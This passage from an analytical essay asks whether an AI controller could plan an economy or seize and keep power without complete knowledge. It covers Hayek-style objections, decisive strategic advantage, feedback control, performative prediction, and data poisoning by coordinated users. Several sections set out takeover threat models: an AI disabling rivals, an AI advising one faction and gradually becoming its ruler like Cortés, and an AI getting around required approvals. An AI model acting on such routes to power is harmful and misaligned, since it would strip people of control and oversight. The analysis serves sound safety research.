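Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their early evidence mostly from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said a store manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to its head office by satellite in 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. Meanwhile, the share of the four largest firms in American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger.

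This evidence is consistent with their prediction but does not test it well, because chains also grow by buying their rivals and most of the growth came before today's AI. Their one example of an AI running a shop is a 2025 experiment by Anthropic. The shop did not make a profit, although AI agents have become much more capable since.

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that large firms can plan only because there are markets outside them. He follows Murray Rothbard, an economist of Mises's school, who held that a firm can tell whether a division is profitable only if other people buy and sell the same things. Davidson's example is General Motors, which collected a great deal of information at its headquarters in the 1920s but discovered in a 1924 downturn that it had no reliable figures for how many cars its dealers were selling. Its president,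 Alfred Sloan, quickly set up a system of dealers' reports and paid another firm for data on new registrations. The example mostly shows a company obtaining facts it had lacked. Rothbard's argument is a better reason for caution, because Walmart can see what other shops charge, while a single firm that owned everything would have no outside prices to consult.

Even a headquarters that met every condition in the model would be far from a complete knowledge advantage. A café company needs to know how many muffins it will sell, but not who is planning a strike or which customers will found a political party. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask which form of ownership produces the most value, and nobody in their model lies to the headquarters or tries to overthrow it. They discuss political power separately. Large firms can lobby governments, and firms whose AI systems choose what people read can influence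 what they believe. A firm could do both while knowing very little about most people's lives.

The economist Daron Acemoglu was more concerned about power than about efficiency. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, he called the idea of socialism planned by AI "only a superficial critique of Hayek". He doubted that AI could do everything markets do with information, but thought that the concentration of power would be dangerous even if it could. His example was the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his view, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as he could, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation.

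This is a strong reason to keep power dispersed, but it gives no reason to expect that a controller would fail for lack of knowledge. If Acemoglu is right, Stalin knew enough to do enormous harm without knowing how to run an economy well. Acemoglu also doubted that markets would keep information dispersed, because Google and Microsoft were building models from which a large share of humanity might get its information. He therefore wanted governments to regulate AI companies to protect decentralisation, although people had used Hayek's arguments for decades to oppose regulation.

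### When everyone else has AI too

A planner's task may grow as its tools improve, because other people will have the same tools. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, call this the problem of other AIs. Once firms and households use AI to buy, sell and negotiate, a planning AI has to predict those systems as well as the people. What each system does will depend on its predictions of what the others will do. If each of a thousand AIs predicts every other, that makes 999,000 predictions, not counting predictions about predictions.

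Robson and Tosi conclude that planning a whole economy is impossible. They also say that a planner would have to follow the relevant thoughts of everyone in the world economy as they occur, but this requirement is too strict. Bakers supply a city with bread by relying on averages, without following anybody's thoughts, and a planning AI could often do the same. The embedded Bayesian agents of the 2025 theory show that the chain of predictions doesn't have to go on forever either, although they need an oracle that no real planner has.

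The problem is worse when the other AIs have a reason to mislead the planner. Suppose the planner sends the most steel to the factories that report the greatest need. Human managers exaggerate, and the planner learns to mark their figures down by a fifth. But a factory's AI could test thousands of reports on a simulation of the planner and send the one that gets the most steel. The planner would then have to work out how each factory's AI had modelled it, and those AIs could change their reports in response.

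How much this adds to the planner's work depends on who controls the other AIs. If they are independent and withhold information, a central AI may fall behind even as it improves. If they share their information with it, they extend what it can observe. Robson and Tosi allow for this exception, but they think nearly all citizens would have to be willing to let their AIs cooperate in this way. A government could also compel citizens to do so, or one company could supply the AI that everybody used.

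### Knowledge that AI would still have to discover

Davidson's main objection is that AI can process existing information but can't discover what Hayek thought markets discover. He borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who asks how much you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water. Most people could not answer until they were standing in an airport beside a free drinking fountain, or had reached a café after walking five miles on a hot day. As with the Walkman, no planner could have collected the preference beforehand.

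The example counts against complete knowledge, but much less against good planning. Davidson accepts that an AI with weather reports and sales records could predict that people will buy more cold drinks on some days than on others. A planner can use that prediction to decide how many cans to send to the café without knowing what any one walker will feel when she gets there.

Davidson also argues that AI looks backward, because it learns from past data, while entrepreneurs look forward. He concludes that AI cannot think outside the box because "the AI is the box". The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is hard to reconcile with this, since an AI found an algorithm that nobody had recorded and that many published results had assumed could not exist. Mathematics is a favourable case for AI, however, because a computer can check a proof without consulting anyone, whereas somebody has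 to offer people a new kind of drink to learn whether they want it.

Nothing prevents a planner from making such offers. Gmeiner and Harper note that around 40% of new consumer products fail, and that only about half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. They think markets have done better than planners because losses soon shut down failed ventures, so a planning AI would need an equally quick way to notice and stop its own mistakes. Some defenders of planning would reserve part of society's labour for experiments and let two or more agencies choose among proposals, so that a single refusal would not end a good idea. An AI could run many more of these trials at once than any ministry, but it would still have to wait for customers to respond.

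## The case that control needs only enough of an advantage

People who expect one AI to take control can accept that it will never know everything about the society it belongs to. They think it could take control anyway, because it only has to know and do enough to beat everyone who opposes it. This is the strongest reply to the argument against total control, since the reply could hold even if Wolpert and Hayek were right.

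In his paper on singletons, Bostrom imagined an agency that gets far ahead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology. It could then use its lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depended on. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading group guide to the book, defines the term as enough superiority, in technology and otherwise, for complete world domination.

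### How a lead could become decisive

Bostrom thinks a lot depends on how quickly a machine goes from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it. If that takes days, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be making the transition at the same time. Leads in past technology races have typically lasted between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union.

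Even a short lead can grow. In Bostrom's example, a machine takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and then only three more to become strongly superintelligent. A rival that starts six months later reaches the same turning point in month fifteen, three months after the leader became strongly superintelligent. The leader could use those three months to disable its rival.

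Grace's guide includes a reply by Paul Christiano, who thinks new technologies seldom let a small group dominate. The group usually sells or leases its technology, which is worth more when more people use it, and the rest of the world does more research than the group can. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. A team with a hundred times that budget would have to become only about 100 times as productive, so his objection is weaker when the group is a very large company or a government.

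One reader answered that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can capture something smaller, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought others were more likely to seize a rich firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal theirs without serious consequences. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world. Christiano and Bostrom disagree mainly about how likely such a jump is.

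A controller does have to know whether its lead is big enough. Readers of the guide disagreed about whether the United States had such a lead when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The lead needed also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology capable of conquering the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

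Bostrom expects a superintelligence to estimate its chances of success more accurately than a government would, and perhaps to be more willing to gamble. It could still be wrong, and a failed attempt would warn everyone else.

### Winning without predicting the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to predict either man's moves and would make the same guesses for both. But he can predict that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that they will get there without knowing which turns the friend will take.

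These are predictions by an onlooker, but the winner may not need to predict the moves either. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of twenty, and whoever takes the last match wins. The second player can always win by making each pair of turns add up to four. If her opponent takes one match, she takes three, and if he takes two, she takes two. This leaves sixteen matches, then twelve, eight, four and none. She never has to predict his next move. Wolpert's theorems imply that there is some question she cannot answer, but she can still win.

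A stronger chess player can rely on her advantage only if the rules are fixed and she can see every move. Even Kasparov might lose if his opponent could add new pieces to the board. In a society, opponents can hide what they are doing or do something the controller has never seen.

A thermostat can control a room's temperature without a winning strategy worked out in advance. It measures the temperature, turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm, and then measures again. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that he can set his thermostat to 20°C and know how warm the room will be tomorrow, although he can't say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many guests he has. The thermostat works without forecasting either, because it corrects errors after they appear. Engineers call this feedback.

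A ruler can use feedback too. If his police can reach any square in ten minutes, he does not have to predict where the next protest will start. But the correction has to come in time. When a shower takes half a minute to respond to the tap, people tend to turn the tap too far and make the water too cold, then too hot. Feedback is useless against an error that nobody can undo, so a ruler whose palace guard plans to kill him in his sleep has to find out beforehand.

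### Taking power, keeping it and governing well

How much a controller needs to know depends on what it wants to do. Suppose a dry valley gets all its water from one dam, and a gang wants to take over the valley. The gang needs to know how many guards the dam has and how to close its gates. It can ignore almost everything about the farms, because every farmer needs water. A credible threat to blow up the dam might even be enough to make the farmers obey. However, the EA Forum entry notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy.

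To stay in power, the gang has to keep learning. Guards may take bribes, and farmers may secretly dig wells or ask a neighbouring valley for help. The gang needs some local knowledge to detect these threats, such as who has been buying drilling equipment. But it is looking for only a few kinds of threat, and crude rules can reduce what it needs to know. If it bans all drilling, it doesn't have to work out which farmers want a well for their crops and which want to escape its control. Bostrom thought a singleton might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

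Governing the valley well for the people who live there is much harder. The gang would need to know which fields are driest this week, which farmers would accept less water for a better road, and what someone might grow if she could experiment. Hayek's argument is mainly about this kind of knowledge. A gang that does not care about the farmers can send every field the same amount of water and still control the dam, though some crops will die and the valley will be poorer.

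These aims overlap, because a controller needs some of what its subjects produce. The gang has to eat, and an AI would need electricity, computer chips and repairs. Many people in different firms and countries each know part of how to supply these things. Until the AI could make everything it needed, it would have to keep those people working, and it would be worse off if they worked badly. Waste would also be more dangerous while the AI had rivals that could overtake it.

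### How far ahead chaos lets anyone see

Even a controller that wants only to stay ahead of its opponents has to predict some way into the future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a machine with unlimited memory and computing power that is still bound by the laws of physics. Quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty in every measurement, so chaos would limit even this machine's forecasts. According to the essay, weather simulations more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than guesses based on the local climate.

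Forecasters can often still predict averages. They can't say whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular day next March, but they can use past records to estimate fairly well how many wet days to expect. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody has settled whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for long.

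One reader replied that controlling something can take less foresight than predicting it. An expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where she can still control it, without calculating where it will be in a minute. Suppose the error in an object's predicted position starts at a millimetre and grows tenfold every day. After six days the forecast is wrong by a kilometre. But a controller who measures the position every morning and corrects it to within a millimetre needs a good forecast for only one day at a time, and the error never exceeds a centimetre.

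Control by feedback works only while the controller stays in contact with what it is steering. Another reader suggested that if human minds are chaotic enough, a stay in the countryside might free somebody from a machine's influence. People who resist a controller can also use feedback, by quickly noticing and undoing what it does. They may then be able to resist it with much less intelligence than it has, unless it can disable them. They could even make some decisions by tossing a coin, provided the controller could not influence the toss. But unpredictability gives limited protection, since some people already manipulate others very well without being able to predict their every thought.

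### How much intelligence speeds up discovery

A controller that wanted to get far ahead of everyone else would probably need new inventions, and somebody would have to test them. In Luuk's model, an agent chooses ideas to test from a pool in which a fraction r would work. It picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of choosing an idea that works is β + (1 − β)r. Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If every test takes the same time, the ratio of their chances shows how much faster the superintelligent agent finds the next working idea:

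| Share of ideas that work | Superintelligent agent's chance | Ordinary agent's chance | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 14.5% | 6.2 |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 90% | 10% | 9 |

The speed-up can never exceed 9, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, however hard the problem is. In Luuk's simulations, where one discovery could make others possible, it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. It was lowest when the agents already knew most of what they needed and Luuk had added no dead ends. Adding three dead ends for every real possibility raised it to 7.5, because the ordinary agent's time rose from 22 units to 98, while the superintelligent agent's rose only from about 12 to 13.

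Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a sudden takeover through new physical technology. Intelligence doesn't help much if the problem is easy, and if it's hard, intelligence helps a lot but the experiments still take time.

The limit of 9 comes from the chosen values of β, not from measurements of people or machines. If the ordinary agent's β is 0.009, the limit is 100 and the simulated speed-up reaches 55. If it is 0.0009, the limit is 1,000 and the simulated speed-up reaches 82. So we can't use the model to determine how much faster a real superintelligence would be.

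Luuk acknowledges that the model's strongest assumption is that intelligence cannot shorten a test. A better instrument would need testing, but it could make later tests much quicker. Suppose a project needs 100 tests of 100 days each. If the first ten produce an instrument that cuts the remaining 90 to ten days each, the project takes 1,900 days instead of 10,000.

Each test in the model also settles only one idea. Luuk argues that more informative tests would add little, because an agent that always chose the best idea would already waste almost no tests. But even that agent needs a separate test for every useful idea, so it would finish sooner if one experiment could settle ten ideas or if ten laboratories could work at once. β also doesn't measure an agent's ability to think of ideas outside the pool, or to learn from one result which other ideas to drop. Luuk responds better to the point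 about parallel laboratories, arguing that some experiments depend on earlier results and some delays are unavoidable, as when a drug trial has to follow patients for five years.

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work. A machine looking for a flaw in a bank's software may be able to test an idea in a fraction of a second, and it does not have to wait for cells to grow. If it already has enough knowledge to take control, it may not need to discover anything new.

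Even in Luuk's simulations, the superintelligent agent may gain enough of an advantage. When tests are slow and nobody has to authorise them, it finishes in 979 units of time, while the ordinary agent needs 8,753. If each unit is a day, the superintelligent agent takes less than three years and the ordinary agent takes twenty-four. That lead of twenty-one years would be about five times as long as America's lead with the atomic bomb. Rivals might shorten it by copying the superintelligent agent's results, but the model leaves out copying. Compulsory approvals nearly double the superintelligent agent's time, to 1,846 units, but they delay the ordinary agent by even more units, so the lead grows slightly. The approvals would not slow the superintelligent agent if it could get around them.

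### What the conquistadors knew

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives examples of small forces that won with partial knowledge. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, knowing very little about the Aztec empire of several million people. Two years later he had taken its capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, though some of his opponents had more cannons.

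Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, thinks better weapons explain only part of this. The conquerors were also skilled at diplomacy and strategy, probably because they or their countrymen had done similar things before. Their opponents had no such experience. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* describes how the Inca emperor Atahualpa, with some 40,000 men stationed nearby, felt he had little to fear from Pizarro, who ambushed and captured him. Although Pizarro knew far less about Peru, he had planned the ambush and Atahualpa did not know about it.

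Critics argued that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption in response, but withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he reports that disease also ravaged Tlaxcala, the city that became Cortés's ally. This doesn't show that disease made no difference, since the disorder may have helped the invaders more than the defenders. Afonso's victories are better evidence on this point because, according to Kokotajlo, plague played no part in them.

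Cortés also made up for much of his ignorance by relying on people who knew more. One was Malintzin, an enslaved Nahua woman whom Maya rulers had given him. She spoke Maya and the Aztecs' language, and University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* says accounts of the time noted her skill at turning enemies into allies. Oxford University Press (2021) describes a picture from a Tlaxcalan history in which she interprets for Cortés while local people bring him provisions, but other sources show there was fighting at that meeting. The Tlaxcalans wanted to appear loyal to Spain to negotiate some autonomy, so their accounts of the alliance should also be read with some caution.

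Local people also made up nearly all of Cortés's army. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Oxford University Press reports that the historian Matthew Restall considers the story of 500 Spaniards overthrowing an empire a myth. Many of the local participants were guides and translators. According to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, allies such as the Tlaxcalans and Texcocans fought to end Aztec domination.

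Cortés still needed some knowledge of his own. The historian Cervantes told Mexico News Daily that when the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, he knew that the city depended on imported supplies. He later cut them off. Like the gang at the dam, he did not need to understand the whole society to find what it could not live without. He was also lucky. Cervantes thinks the Aztecs could have finished off the Spaniards as they fled.

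The conquests therefore support Bostrom's view that partial knowledge can be enough. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known it much better than he did. But Cortés could use a great deal of other people's knowledge, as long as they were willing to help. Some city-states refused to join him, and others joined and then left. The Tlaxcalans might have refused too if they had known the Spaniards would later break their treaties.

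Kokotajlo thinks an AI could win in a similar way, by advising one group of people in a conflict and gradually becoming their ruler. Its human allies could supply the local knowledge it lacked, so its success might depend on whether they realised in time what it was doing.

The Spaniards took much longer to secure power than to seize it. They captured the Inca capital, Cuzco, in 1533 and later ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. He escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he failed to retake the capital. The Spaniards did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

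## Whether people's reactions defeat the forecaster

Pizarro's ambush succeeded partly because Atahualpa knew nothing about it. A controller that governs for decades cannot hide all its plans and forecasts, and people who learn of a forecast may act differently. Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. If this influence always made predictions false, no amount of data would let a controller make accurate public forecasts about the society it ruled.

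In 1928, before he and John von Neumann founded game theory, the economist Oskar Morgenstern came close to claiming that people's reactions defeat the forecaster. Many economists at the time hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that Morgenstern thought this was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so invalidate itself.

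Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Holmes can stay on the train to Dover or get off at an earlier station. If he expects Moriarty to be waiting in Dover, he should get off early. But Moriarty can work this out and wait at the earlier station. Holmes should then go on to Dover, but Moriarty can work that out too. Morgenstern concluded that "from so much thinking, there would have come no action" (quoted in *Wrestling with Complexity*, 2013).

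### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. They only needed to assume that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Suppose that every afternoon a town's traffic office publishes a forecast of the share of drivers who will take the bridge home. When the forecast is 0%, the actual share is 80%, and each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the actual share by half a point. If p is the forecast share and y is the actual share, then y = 0.8 − 0.5p.

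If the office publishes a forecast of 80%, only 40% of drivers take the bridge. If it publishes 40%, then 60% do. To find a forecast that comes true, the office can set y equal to p. This gives 1.5p = 0.8, so p is about 0.533. When the office publishes 53.3%, that share of drivers take the bridge. This forecast is stable, meaning that it comes true after people have reacted to it.

A simple drawing shows Simon's argument that a stable forecast must exist. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1. The diagonal from the bottom left to the top right marks the forecasts that come true. Another line, from the left edge to the right edge, shows the outcome of each forecast once people have reacted to it. If that line has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. A theorem by the mathematician L.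 E. J. Brouwer extends the result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

The drawing shows that a stable forecast exists but not what it is. To calculate it, the forecaster has to know how people will react, which can be hard to find out. Simon was writing about elections, where a poll may draw voters towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is. A pollster who does not know which is stronger cannot tell whether to adjust the published figure up or down.

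Later economists also questioned how often the 1954 result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a correct public prediction might not exist unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy was otherwise well behaved. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2026), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, point out that the 1954 papers showed only that reactions *might* not spoil a forecast. John Muth then built on those papers his influential theory of rational expectations, which assumes that reactions do no harm. Modigliani and Simon themselves took a negative view of that theory.

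### When the response jumps

Suppose a school tutors any pupil whose published chance of graduating is below 50%. One pupil will graduate if she gets a tutor and fail if she does not. If her forecast is below 50%, she gets a tutor and graduates, so the forecast is too low. If it is 50% or higher, she gets no tutor and fails, so the forecast is too high. On a graph of outcome (1 for graduating, 0 for failing) against forecast, the response line jumps over the diagonal, where the two are equal, so no forecast stays correct once published.

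Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use a response like this in *Performative Prediction* to show that a forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake will alternate between 1 and 0 and never settle. The least bad choice is to publish 0.5 every time, though each forecast will still be off by 0.5.

The forecaster can at least make calibrated forecasts by choosing at random. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the forecaster said they would. Suppose the school has many such pupils and publishes a forecast of 0.49 for a random half of them and 0.51 for the rest. The first half get tutors and graduate, and the others fail. Half of all these pupils graduate, which matches the forecasts of about 50%.

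In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts, however abruptly people react to them. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how people will react. It publishes forecasts for many rounds, adjusting its rule after each outcome, and then picks one of its past rules at random for each new forecast. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the error.

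This answers Morgenstern, but calibration is a weak requirement. The school's forecasts don't help tell which pupils will graduate. They even mislead anyone who looks closely, because the pupils with the slightly lower forecast all graduate. Perdomo's guarantee covers only checks that treat nearly equal forecasts in nearly the same way.

Jumps are also less common in crowds than in individuals. One driver either takes the bridge or does not, so her response has to jump at some point. But if a thousand drivers each avoid the bridge once the forecast passes their own limit, and those limits vary, a small rise in the forecast deters only a few of them. The number crossing jumps only if many drivers share the same limit or act together, as union members do in a strike. An unorganised crowd is therefore easier to forecast publicly than an organised one, which gives a controller a reason to keep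 people from organising.

### Finding a stable forecast by trial and error

Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning, where a model makes predictions about many people at once. They describe people's reactions with a *distribution map*, written D(θ), which gives the data that would result from using a model with settings θ. For example, a bank may use a model to predict who will default. If the bank charges more interest to applicants the model rates as risky, more of them default, so a different model would produce different data.

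Perdomo and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of good model. A *stable* model has the lowest error on the data it produces, so retraining it on those data would not change it. An *optimal* model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that model would produce.

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a model to the latest data, use it, collect new data and fit it again. Whether this settles down depends on three numbers:

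- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data, or how far they move when the model's settings change by one unit.
- γ (gamma) measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best settings.
- β (beta) measures how much the slope of that error curve changes when the data move by one unit.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β, because each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ.

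In the bridge example, raising the forecast by one unit lowers the outcome by half a unit, so ε is 0.5. If the office measures its error as half the squared difference between forecast and outcome, γ and β are both 1. The distance from the stable forecast should therefore halve each round. Suppose the office simply publishes the previous day's outcome as its next forecast:

| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast's distance from 0.533 |
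|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.017 |

The office gets close to the stable forecast within a week without understanding why drivers react as they do.

If drivers reacted twice as strongly, so that y = 1 − p, the same method would fail. Starting from 0.8, the office would publish 0.2, then 0.8, then 0.2 again, even though 0.5 is a stable forecast. But somebody who noticed the pattern could try the midpoint. The failure to converge shows only that this search method does not work, not that people are unpredictable.

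Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that kept retraining its model on real credit records while applicants altered details such as how many credit lines they had open. The model stabilized within a few rounds when these changes were hard for applicants to make, but not when they were very easy. The applicants' reactions followed a formula, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how real borrowers behave.

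### Being right by changing people

Morgenstern treated a forecast's influence as a source of error, but a forecaster can also use it to be right more often. Suppose a video site predicts whether a viewer will watch a certain kind of video, and gives more prominence to videos it expects her to watch. Her chance of watching is 60% plus three-tenths of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. This is a version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, and it gives the following results for three possible forecasts:

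| Forecast | Her actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, which ignores her reaction | 63% | 0.2340 |
| 64.3%, the stable forecast | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| 75%, the optimal forecast | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal forecast overstates her chance of watching by 7.5 points, yet it has the lowest error. It moves her actual chance further from 50%, which makes her choice easier to predict.

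Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce error. *Learning* means describing people's present behaviour better, and *steering* means moving them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. If the site changes its forecast from 64.3% to 75%, it describes the viewer's present behaviour worse, which adds 0.0115 to its error. Her change in behaviour then reduces the error by 0.0161, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

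Perdomo's 2025 paper gives a more extreme example, in which an event's true chance is one percentage point above the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and slightly above 50% is calibrated but has little idea what will happen. A forecaster who publishes 0% makes the chance 1%, and one who publishes 100% makes it 99%, so a forecaster can choose either outcome and be right 99 times in 100.

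Such a forecaster becomes more accurate without learning anything new about people. Performativity can therefore help a powerful controller, which can make up for missing knowledge by making its subjects more alike or more obedient. This weakens the link in the four-step argument between what an embedded knower misses and what it can control.

Self-defeating forecasts are also less of a problem for a controller than for an economist. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who predict an illness to prevent it. If a ruler expects a riot and sends police, and no riot happens, his forecast was false, but he got what he wanted.

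### How far platforms can steer people

Steering works only if people respond, and Hardt and colleagues proposed a measure of how much they do. A platform's *performative power* is the largest average change in its users' behaviour that it could cause by any of the actions open to it. In symbols,

P = max over f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what she would do if the platform took action f, dist is the distance between the two, and E averages over chance. A platform without this power cannot change what its users do, much as a small farmer cannot change the market price of wheat.

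In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured part of this power for online search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that secretly rearranged their results at random, and they made about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the drop in clicks reached 66%. The effect of ranking looked even larger on Bing, but participants used it too little for a precise estimate.

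The figure for advertising is smaller. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on an earlier finding that an advertisement in the first slot gets 0.0048 more clicks per showing than one in the second, an increase of 21%.

To estimate the effect on a whole business, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. If demotion cuts those visits by a cautious 80% of that 66%, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 of the site's traffic, or about 30%. The question matters legally because the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service.

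These figures are lower bounds, because each experiment tried only a few of the actions open to the platform. But they concern choices that matter little to the person making them, since clicking on the wrong link wastes only a few seconds. The experiments give no reason to think that a search engine could have the same effect on a serious decision, such as getting 42% of strikers to return to work.

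### People who want the forecast to fail

Holmes has much more at stake than a web user, and game theory later gave him a way to keep Moriarty from reliably predicting his choice. The economist Yasuhiro Sakai recounts that Morgenstern came back to the duel in 1935 as a puzzle he had not solved, although von Neumann had already published the basic mathematics in 1928. The solution is a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing at random with carefully set odds. If Holmes cares only about avoiding Moriarty, he should toss a coin to pick his station. Even if Moriarty knows everything about Holmes's character, he will then pick the right station only half the time.

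Defying a predictor by choosing at random can mean often giving up the option you prefer. Suppose escaping at Dover, where Holmes can board a ship, is worth two points to him, escaping at the earlier station is worth one, and being caught is worth nothing. He should then go to Dover, the station he would prefer, only one time in three. He gets an average of 2/3 of a point whether Moriarty waits at Dover (2/3 × 1) or at the earlier station (1/3 × 2), so Moriarty gains nothing by knowing the odds. But Moriarty could make the random choice useless by posting a man at each station.

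People can also spoil a forecast without meaning to, by looking after their own interests. Suppose a bank notices that people with few credit cards tend to repay their loans, and starts lending on that basis. Applicants then cancel their spare cards to qualify. This makes them no more likely to repay, so the number of cards no longer predicts repayment well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. As Polakow and colleagues put it, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

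The American economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic policy in 1976. A pattern in past data reflects how people behaved under past policies, and it may vanish when a government tries to exploit it. Suppose firms have hired more workers whenever prices rose unexpectedly, because they mistook the rise for extra demand. If a government then pushes up prices every year to create jobs, firms will come to expect the increases and stop hiring extra workers in response. Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and expect instead of relying on the pattern. His criticism is therefore a serious objection to a controller that only extrapolates from records, but less serious for one that understands why people acted as they did.

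Users can also mislead a model on purpose by acting together. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem about a group that makes up a share α of the people whose data train a model. Its members add some rare signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in a video, and pair it with the label they want the model to learn. If the signal would otherwise turn up in a share ξ of the data, then the chance that the model gives the desired label to something carrying the signal is at least

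1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ.

Suppose the group made 1% of a million videos and put a signal in all 10,000 of them, and the same signal appears by accident in one in 10,000 of the other videos, or about 99. A model that learns from all million videos will associate the signal with the group's label, and the formula gives a chance of success of at least 99%. The group also gains more from fooling the model if the model's predictions have a large effect on what its members earn, so a platform that is good at steering people gives them a stronger reason to deceive it.

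This works only while the platform trains on whatever it receives. If the platform discovered the watermark, it could throw out the watermarked videos. The group also has to agree on a signal without the platform finding out, which would be difficult if a controller read everybody's messages.

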